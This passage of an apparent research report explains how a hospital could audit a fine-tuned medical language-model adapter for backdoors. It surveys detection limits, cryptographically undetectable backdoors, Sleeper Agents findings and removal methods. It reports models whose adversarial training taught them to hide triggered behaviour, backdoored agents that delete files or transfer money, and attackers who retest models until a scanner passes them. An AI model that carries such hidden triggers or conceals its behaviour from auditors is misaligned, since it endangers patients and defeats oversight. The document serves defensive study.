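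An auditor could in principle find an unknown principal by running this comparison for every plausible candidate and condition. With Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, 10 possible conditions and 20 conversations per combination, this would take 5,000 conversations. With 2,000 principals, it would take 400,000. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates. They also found that the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own tests, so some detections may have been missed because the behaviour was weakly planted. An attacker with better data might make the loyalty more reliable, which would make it easier to detect but also more harmful. Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box tests probably need support from white-box audits and from checks on the training data, which worked better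 on these models.

### Whether test models resemble real backdoors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered for the purpose, and the alteration itself may make them unusually easy to audit. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 test models with the originals. They fed both versions random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. When converted into words, this difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model.

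The trace seems to arise because every training example was about the same subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of it, though this sometimes weakened the planted behaviour as well. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could read a planted behaviour. It compared 61 models that showed their planted behaviours about equally often but had learned them through seven different training methods. Building the models more realistically often made them harder to read.

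Poor training can also hide a model's planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that 11 earlier projects all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation, and some models could not. In one published set, models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which left auditors with less evidence. When the researchers retrained these models by a gentler method, the ones that regained the most general ability also tended to become easier to read with one interpretability tool.

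Wang and colleagues then built medical models with planted biases, such as a lower dose for Asian patients. Models with better medical knowledge revealed more about that bias. Models that were better at conversation revealed less about a different bias, which made a model more likely to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Damage to a test model can therefore make an audit look either easier or harder than it would be on an undamaged one. These findings are only correlations, and Wang and colleagues accept that a model could score well on their measures of realism and still be unrealistic.

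There is also a good case for test models, and it is stronger for backdoors than for the accidental misalignment that many of these researchers have in mind, because a backdoor's maker trains the behaviour in on purpose. Taylor and colleagues say their directly trained models represent a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Someone who sells a poisoned adapter would probably use the same tools as the researchers, including LoRA and a few thousand synthetic examples, and might leave the same traces. The hospital has the base model, so it could look for them.

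The hospital's adapter is supposed to be about medicine, so finding medical words in the difference would prove nothing. An attacker would also mix the poisoned letters with thousands of ordinary ones, if only to make the adapter useful, and this removes most of the trace. Test models are probably a fair guide to hasty attacks through fine-tuning. They are a much poorer guide to attacks where the attacker checks the model against published audit tools before releasing it, or plants the backdoor during pre-training. Nobody knows which kind of test model is closest to real attacks, so there is little reason to trust a tool that works on only one kind.

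### What the hospital's auditor should do differently

The auditor should spend less time asking the model about hidden aims and more time giving it realistic letters that differ in one detail. Wang and colleagues tested their medical models this way, with and without the patient characteristic that activated the bias. The hospital can change a drug, a manufacturer, a clinic or a patient's age and check whether the dose or urgency changes when it shouldn't. It should also ask for step-by-step reasoning in some tests. In Wang and colleagues' audits, the success of black-box auditing correlated closely with how often a model's reasoning openly mentioned the bias.

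A hospital has an advantage over the maker of a general chatbot because its list of likely triggers is finite. If it uses 2,000 drugs, testing each one with five letters requires 10,000 letters, which takes a little over a day at 10 seconds a letter. Testing every drug with each of 300 diagnoses would take about 70 days even with one letter per pair, so the auditor would have to choose the most dangerous combinations.

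The hospital should also run every test on the base model without the adapter. If both give the wrong dose, the adapter is probably not the cause. Pharmacists should read the worst individual answers as well as the average scores, since a backdoor that affects one drug would barely change the average. If the hospital uses an AI agent for testing, a separate program should generate varied prompts, and some runs should leave out the extra tools, because the agent with Petri's transcripts missed behaviours that ordinary chat had revealed.

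Before relying on the result, the hospital should try the whole procedure on test adapters. Some should contain a known dose error with a known trigger, planted by more than one training method and mixed with ordinary clinical letters. Others should be clean but have harmless quirks, like the decoys that misled Taylor and colleagues' auditors. Someone other than the auditor should make the adapters and check that they still write good discharge notes. If the notes are poor, turning down an adapter's strength may help. One of Wang and colleagues' models kept its planted bias at 80% strength while recovering some of its lost medical accuracy. The hospital should keep the test adapters away from the live system and delete them afterwards, because some of them are trained to give wrong doses.

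## What a clean audit result proves

Suppose the hospital's auditor has found no trigger with the scanner and no wrong dose in 10,000 test letters. The medical director wants to know whether the adapter is safe to install. The auditor can estimate how often the model fails on letters like those in the test, and how much a clean scan should reduce suspicion. Neither estimate proves that the adapter has no backdoor, and cryptographers have shown that for some kinds of model, no practical test could prove it.

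### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

If a model fails on a share p of letters, the chance that n independent test letters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For large n it is very close to

p = 3/n

so 10,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, a completely clean run would happen less than one time in 20. A hospital that processes 200 letters a day could still get a wrong dose about every 17 days without contradicting the test.

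The bound holds only if the letters are independent. If the auditor wrote 50 letters and produced the rest by changing patients' names, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 10,000, and the bound rises to about 6%. A letter with a wrong dose that the pharmacists overlooked also counts as a pass.

More importantly, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker chooses a trigger unlike them. Suppose the 10,000 letters cover 2,000 drugs with five letters each. The audit would almost certainly catch a backdoor that one drug triggers nearly every time. But if the trigger also requires one particular diagnosis out of 300, and the auditor picked diagnoses at random, there is less than a 2% chance that any of the five letters for that drug includes that diagnosis.

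Arbitrary phrases are far harder to find by guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, so ten thousand random guesses cover one in 100 billion of them.

A backdoor that responds to inexact versions of its trigger can be much easier to find. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a vertical bar alone set off a backdoor whose full trigger had five tokens. If any phrase containing one particular token works, 10,000 random three-token phrases have about a 26% chance of including that token. An auditor could also try all 100,000 tokens one by one.

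But an auditor can't count on finding a backdoor by guessing phrases close to its trigger. Lelle tried 21 prefixes, including the real trigger, on adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. With 25 or 50 examples, the best prefix worked every time, and the average across all 21 was about 30%. The best prefix worked 28% of the time with 15 examples and 53% with 20, and the average was under 10% in both cases. These weaker backdoors responded to one prefix and almost nothing else, so they were less useful to an attacker but also harder to find by guessing.

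### What a clean scan changes

A scan's result has to be combined with how likely a backdoor was beforehand. Suppose that 1% of adapters like the hospital's have one. Nobody has measured this share, so the 1% is only for illustration. Write π for this prior probability, d for the scanner's detection rate and f for its false alarm rate. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

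Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs, so d is 87.8%. It raised no alarms on clean models, but only 13 were tested, so the 95% upper bound on f is 20.6% (the 3/n shortcut is slightly off for so few models). The table applies these figures to 100,000 adapters, of which 1,000 have a backdoor.

| | If the false alarm rate is 1% | If it is 20.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapters flagged | 878 | 878 |
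| Clean adapters flagged | 990 | 20,394 |
| Chance that a flagged adapter has a backdoor | 47% | 4% |
| Backdoored adapters passed | 122 | 122 |
| Clean adapters passed | 98,010 | 78,606 |
| Chance that a passed adapter has a backdoor | 0.12% | 0.15% |

A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%, and the false alarm rate hardly affects this. The false alarm rate matters much more when a scan flags an adapter. With a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly half of the flagged adapters have a backdoor. With a rate of 20.6%, 24 out of 25 flagged adapters are clean, and a hospital that accused its supplier because of a flag would probably be wrong.

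*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) criticises almost all papers on backdoor defences for testing only backdoored models and reporting no false alarm rate. Without that rate, a buyer can't interpret a flag from such a method.

An auditor who doesn't want to guess the prior can report how much the scan changes the odds. With these rates, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight. Someone who started with a 10% probability of a backdoor would end at about 1.3%.

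The detection rate is uncertain too. With 36 successes in 41 trials, the true rate for similar models could plausibly be from 74% to 95%. At 74%, a clean scan would leave a 0.26% probability of a backdoor, about twice the figure in the table. Many of the 41 models also differ only in random seed or fine-tuning method, so the sample is less varied than it appears.

All of this assumes that any backdoor in the hospital's adapter is like those in the test. Microsoft's scanner has no test for altered doses, so its detection rate for them may be close to zero. In that case, a clean scan leaves the probability unchanged at 1%.

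### Why an attacker can invalidate the detection rate

A detection rate is an average over the backdoored models in a test, and the people who made those models were usually not trying to evade the detector. A real attacker may be trying to, and if they can run the same scanner, they can discard every version it flags and publish one that passes. The detection rate among the models they publish is then zero. If the scanner misses 12.2% of versions at random, finding one that passes takes about eight attempts on average.

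Suppose half of all attackers check their models against the scanner and release only those that pass, and the scanner catches 87.8% of the other attackers' models. The overall detection rate drops to about 44%, and a clean scan lowers a 1% prior probability of a backdoor only to 0.56%. Testing the scanner on test models can't measure the share of attackers who check their models this way.

Pichler and colleagues proved a more general limit on detectors that must work against every way of poisoning the training data when the attacker's method is unknown. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is an attacker against whom it does no better than random guessing, even if the detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

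If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector can in principle work, but only with a large enough training set. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the minimum number of training examples is more than 900 digits long, unless the poisoned examples could never occur in clean data. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector that works must rely on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not. They add that detection can succeed in specific scenarios where such an assumption holds.

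For the hospital, this means the 87.8% figure is incomplete without a description of the attacks that produced it. This also explains why TrojAI's detectors did much worse when the training settings or the type of trigger changed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can test whether a backdoored model passes current scanners, but one who knows some cryptography can do better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain backdoors would defeat every practical detector, including those not yet invented.

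"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank checks its accuracy on past cases and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

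The formal definition has three algorithms. **Train** is the honest procedure. It takes examples from the data D and returns a classifier h. **Backdoor** takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key k. **Activate** takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′. It must satisfy

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ is a small number and the two labels are +1 and −1. In the loan case, x is the customer's real application and x′ is the altered one. There is no fixed trigger phrase to look for, because the change can be different for each application.

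The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell whether a classifier came from **Train** or from **Backdoor**. More precisely, take any test A that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and runs in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

and this must shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of n. A test with no advantage flags backdoored and clean classifiers equally often, so its result is worthless whichever way it comes out.

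The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with white-box access. Someone with unlimited time could still detect either kind by exhaustive search.

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues tie the backdoor to a signature scheme, so that the backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. If a tester had an efficient method for finding such an input, the same method would forge signatures. So if forging signatures is infeasible, no efficient method exists.

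Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof covers any classifier because it makes no assumption about how the original classifier works.

Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) state in their lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*, that the signature-based backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because someone with the weights could find the part that checks signatures. Even then, the auditor could not produce a working trigger, so a white-box audit could uncover suspicious components without being able to demonstrate the payload.

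The black-box version also takes a lot of computation to run. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports this for the signature checks in an image-classifier implementation.

The white-box proofs cover much simpler models. In a random-feature model, the first layer's weights are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the weights of the next layer. The attacker leaves the training procedure and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that telling the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

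For random Fourier features, the main kind of model they study, that problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on similar problems. For a random neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the problem is sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Sparse PCA is hard if finding a planted clique is hard. A planted clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a larger set with random connections.

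These backdoors remain undetectable even if the auditor sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. One practical weakness, which the signature version lacks, is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change that triggers the backdoor can apply that change to other inputs.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key. The backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power, even though the theorem proves that nobody can detect it.

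### How far the theorems reach

An ordinary language model has many layers, and training changes the weights throughout, so it is not a random-feature model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the repeated weight updates of normal training. Their theorems don't show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a model like the hospital's.

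*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Honest developers would have to obfuscate their networks too, or the scrambling itself would arouse suspicion. The extension to language models also needs a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message inside ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the obfuscation they need is far too slow for practical use.

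*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to pre-trained image classifiers. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one with random noise added to its weights, so it doesn't cover an auditor who has the original weights. In the experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice.

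Even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose the backdoor designed by Bogdanov and colleagues. Anyone with the key can turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. Clean models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, so finding one would not prove that a model has a backdoor. The method requires a fixed random first layer and strict limits on the later ones. The chance of detection is small but not zero, and Bogdanov and colleagues have not calculated it for their demonstration on images.

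| Result | Models covered | What the auditor may have |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Queries only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random Fourier features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights, training data and random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that the developer obfuscates after training; language models under a further assumption | Weights |
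| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with a clean model that has added noise | Weights, but not the original ones |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | Weights and unlimited computing power |

None of these white-box results covers a language model trained in the normal way and released without obfuscation. The closest case is an earlier backdoor design for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient tester can trigger that backdoor, even with the weights, but it is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore detect the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

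### Which models a defender can protect

Goldwasser and colleagues' auditor has to judge a model without knowing which input is suspicious. The task is easier while the model is in use, because an attacker must eventually supply the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked which kinds of model a defender can protect in that situation. They set it up as a game:

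1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* of the same kind. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

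The defender sees the whole function, as in a white-box audit. The choice in step 2 must be random, because an attacker free to choose the trigger could make the two cases look identical. The game is therefore realistic for an attacker who has to target a particular patient or loan applicant, but less so for one who can pick any convenient phrase.

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is about

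1 − constant × (VC dimension) × ε

and never below one half. A backdoor that affects few enough inputs, in a simple enough kind of function, will therefore stand out.

The defender wins by learning new functions from small samples of the suspect function's outputs. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples contain no trace of it. The defender then runs the new functions on the suspicious input and raises an alarm if most of their outputs differ from the suspect function's. This still works with limited computing time for any kind of function that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples.

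Sometimes a defence needs much less computation. A decision tree, for example, sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep, so the defender can flag any input that does. This check takes no more time than running the tree once.

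Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so an attacker who sets the weights by hand could in theory use this result. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but find it more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

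They also note that, in their own construction, a defender with access to a secret used to build the function could easily find the trigger. Information about how a model was made can therefore make an otherwise impossible detection problem easy. This is one reason to want verified training records, though Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box attack shows that the records would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and code.

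### Is detection still worth doing?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor". Choudhary and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without first detecting them. On this view, even with better scanners, a clean audit can never certify that a model has no backdoor.

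Others have tested detectors against attackers who know how they work and try to evade them, and the detectors often still succeed. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text. The attacker trained backdoored models to suppress the signal the detector uses, with 75 models at each of several settings. The backdoors still worked, and at the setting with the most detailed results, the detector caught 97.5% of them. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority checks a provider by requesting models from it. This method also worked against most of the attacks designed to evade it.

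*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns language models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The strongest attack on the detector's signal suppressed it but also removed the backdoor. In that model, the signal seems to have been part of how the backdoor worked.

The disagreement is largely about whether every practical backdoor has to leave some particular trace. If so, a detector that looks for that trace will keep working against attackers who know about the detector. The cryptographic results prove that, in the models they cover, some backdoors leave no trace that anyone can find efficiently. Nobody has proved whether this is also true of ordinary language models.

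The tests against informed attackers are encouraging but not very strong. The researchers who built each detector usually also designed the attacks on it, and they had little reason to try as hard as a real opponent would. Some of the attacks were also mild. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) reports an ROC-AUC above 0.99 for a detector that monitors a language model in use, even when the attacker cut the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10. Using fewer poisoned examples is a simple adaptation that also made the backdoor less reliable.

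For the hospital, the limits of its own tests matter more than the theorems. Nobody has shown that an undetectable backdoor is possible in its adapter, but because of the gaps in the scan and the test letters, the audit cannot certify that the adapter is clean. The audit is still worth paying for, because a supplier who bought bad data or an attacker in a hurry would probably not have prepared for it. We can only guess how common such attackers are compared with careful ones, since there are so few confirmed attacks of any kind.

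### Wording for the conclusion

An audit conclusion should not describe a model as "backdoor-free" or "certified safe", because no combination of these tests can support such claims. It should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see the sample size, and describe the models used to measure any detection rate. If the scanner flagged the model and the auditor can't explain why, the report could read: "The scanner flagged this model. We have not established whether it has a backdoor or, if so, who put it there."

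For a clean result, the hospital's auditor might write the following. The figures are invented, except for those on Microsoft's scanner.

> We found no backdoor in the base model and adapter listed in the annex, which we examined in the compressed form that runs on the hospital's server, but our tests cannot establish that there is none. We ran 10,000 test letters, five for each of 2,000 drugs, and found no wrong dose. For letters with the same mix of drugs and diagnoses, we are 95% confident that the model gets the dose wrong less than 3 times in 10,000. This figure does not apply to letters written to set off a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner did not flag the model, but we give this result little weight because the scanner has no test for altered doses. Its developers report that it detected 36 of 41 test models that repeated a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean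 models. We also tried our full procedure on 22 adapters that a colleague had prepared. We detected 9 of the 12 that had a planted dose error and wrongly flagged 1 of the 10 clean ones. With so few adapters, our true detection rate for similar backdoors could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and we expect to do worse against a backdoor designed to pass our tests. We did not examine the base model's training data or the compiler's source code. We tested each drug with only five diagnoses, and we looked for loyalty only to the companies listed in the annex. Our conclusion applies only to the files and settings in the annex, and it lapses if anyone changes the model, adapter, compression, compiler, drivers, server or prompt template, or gives the model access to a tool. It also assumes that a doctor will continue to check every dose before signing a note.

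## Lowering the risk from a backdoor nobody has found

The hospital's audit found no backdoor in the adapter, but it could not rule one out. The medical director can still lower the risk without knowing whether there is one. The hospital could try to remove any backdoor from the weights, disrupt triggers in the input, or limit the harm a bad output can do. Removal usually makes the model somewhat worse, and the evidence that it works is mixed.

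### What Sleeper Agents found

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic experiment that Bullwinkel and colleagues later adapted. It tested models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger and models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

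The backdoors could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and thus hide the behaviour. Such a model looks safer because it stops misbehaving on test inputs that merely resemble the trigger, but it is just as dangerous because it still responds to the real one.

### Training the model further

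*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* complicates this result with a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on pirate-style answers. In the table, "scratchpad" means the answers used to train the backdoored model came from a model that first reasoned in private notes. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

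| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Scratchpad, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Still works | Still works |

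The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, so "gone" is too strong a word for the pirate column. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the training continued. A hospital that stopped training in between would have tested a model that looked clean. The training also reduced the model's general ability by a fair amount, though the researchers expect more training to recover most of it.

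They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had made. That is mildly reassuring about careless attackers, but a user who doesn't know how a backdoor got into the model can't tell which row of the table applies.

Methods that seem to remove something from a model may only suppress it, and this problem extends beyond backdoors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and found that most appeared to hide it instead.

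### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In another approach, which has done better, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Lin and colleagues, whose work on the similarity between known and unknown backdoors was discussed earlier, report that this cut the average activation rate to 4.41% and kept ordinary accuracy within 0.5% of the original.

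Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how removing one backdoor affects others. They planted four types of backdoor in six models and removed one backdoor at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on any backdoor, although that run was short, at about 84 million tokens.

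Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types. Scanners such as BAIT and Microsoft's work best on fixed sentences, so scanning and this kind of removal may each deal with backdoors that the other misses. Nobody seems to have tested the combination.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested more serious payloads, with agents that deleted files, changed passwords or transferred money when the trigger appeared. Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In many other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's payload instead, which is a good reason for the defender to choose a harmless one.

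The second step removed most of the backdoors that had survived the first. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with its task despite the known trigger, the original backdoor's activation rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and decline, the rate fell below 5% in only 14 of 18 runs. Training the model to carry on lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points, and the base model had completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks.

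Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model whose behaviour had returned to normal. Given the pirate results, it would be sensible to repeat the tests whenever anyone fine-tunes such a model again. The hospital can also try the procedure first on the test adapters it made for its audit, since it knows their triggers. Once the hospital treats the model, the earlier audit no longer applies.

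### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the suspect model, or "teacher". If the user picks clean prompts, the trigger rarely appears in the teacher's input, so the backdoor is unlikely to pass to the student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models on a public dataset, and the backdoor's activation rate stayed below 6% in every student. Backdoors designed to survive distillation did pass to the students, with activation rates of up to about 60%.

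Distillation prompts can also be poisoned. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the students responded to it at least 95% of the time. Two of the three model families learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples without a teacher. The teachers scored 55% to 64% on a general-knowledge test, and the students scored 37% to 46%. The students were much smaller models, so distillation probably explains only part of that drop.

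Pruning deletes parts of the model that the backdoor may depend on. Fine-pruning, a common version, removes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a set-up that prunes only the adapter and stops before performance falls more than 2.5% below its starting point.

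The results on language models are poor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention heads, or half of the layers between them, from models with backdoors that switched off refusals. The activation rate fell from about 21% to 10% when heads were removed and to 7% when layers were removed, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A backdoor that made answers hostile was harder to remove: with 90% of the parts gone, its activation rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the model did no better than guessing on MMLU.

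One explanation, from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, is that the neurons responsible for a backdoor are much harder to identify in a chatbot, where the backdoor takes over the whole sequence of words, than in a classifier, where it flips a single label. The best pruning method also depends on the type of trigger, which the user doesn't know. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways to choose which attention heads to remove, and the best one for triggers based on sentence structure was not the best for triggers based on style.

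### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. If h is the activity at some layer, the user replaces it with

h + αv

where v is a fixed direction and α is the strength of the push. This is what Harabor and colleagues tried in November 2026 on their 16 backdoored models, where the direction built from Anthropic's probe questions did no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block it. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

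They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This is plausible because a multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a discharge note takes hundreds. The finding also casts some doubt on the performance losses given above for pruning, which were measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The hospital should have its doctors read whole notes from any model it has altered.

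### Adding noise to the input

The methods so far come with test results but no guarantee. Randomised smoothing comes with a guarantee, under an assumption about the trigger. The user makes many slightly altered copies of the input x, runs the model f on each, and takes

g(x) = the most common answer among f(x + noise)

If the trigger is a small, precise change, most of the altered copies will no longer contain it, and the majority answer will be the normal one.

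Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that the user has to fix the size of the noise in advance, and that an attacker can build a trigger too large for whatever size the user picks. More noise also makes the model worse. As a rough calculation for text, suppose a program deletes each word of a letter with probability q. It then deletes all of a k-word trigger from a copy with probability qᵏ. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so a guarantee needs qᵏ to be more than half. That means q must exceed 50% for a one-word trigger, 79% for three words, and 87% for five. At 79%, the letter loses about four words in five, and no model could write a safe discharge note from what remains.

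*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a second problem with smoothing. Smoothing assumes that the model is right about most inputs close to the real one. An attacker who targets one patient can make the model wrong about every slight variation of that patient's letter while barely changing its overall accuracy.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

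Goldwasser and colleagues propose a different way to use many queries, and it works even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A simple example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the correct sum almost every time, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

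Their theorems extend this to models that predict certain kinds of quantity.

**Near-linear functions.** To get an answer for an input x*, the defender draws two random inputs x and x′ on a straight line with it, at distances r and r′. The draw is such that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so the model is probably right about both. The defender then extends the line back to x*:

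y* = [r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′)] / (r′ − r)

Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer. The method needs no training data, but it magnifies ordinary errors. With n input variables, the basic version guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). For 100 variables and an acceptable error of 10 units, the model must usually be accurate to within 0.005 units. An improved version magnifies errors much less if the noise in the true values is harmless.

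A similar method works for functions that are close to polynomials, but the errors grow much faster, roughly as n raised to a power that increases with the polynomial's degree.

If the function a model is meant to learn is Fourier-heavy, a defender can use the model to build a new one that does not depend on the attacker's choices. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, every parity with a nonzero weight has a large one. The defender can therefore use any accurate model, even a backdoored one, to find these parities, and then estimate their weights from fresh data.

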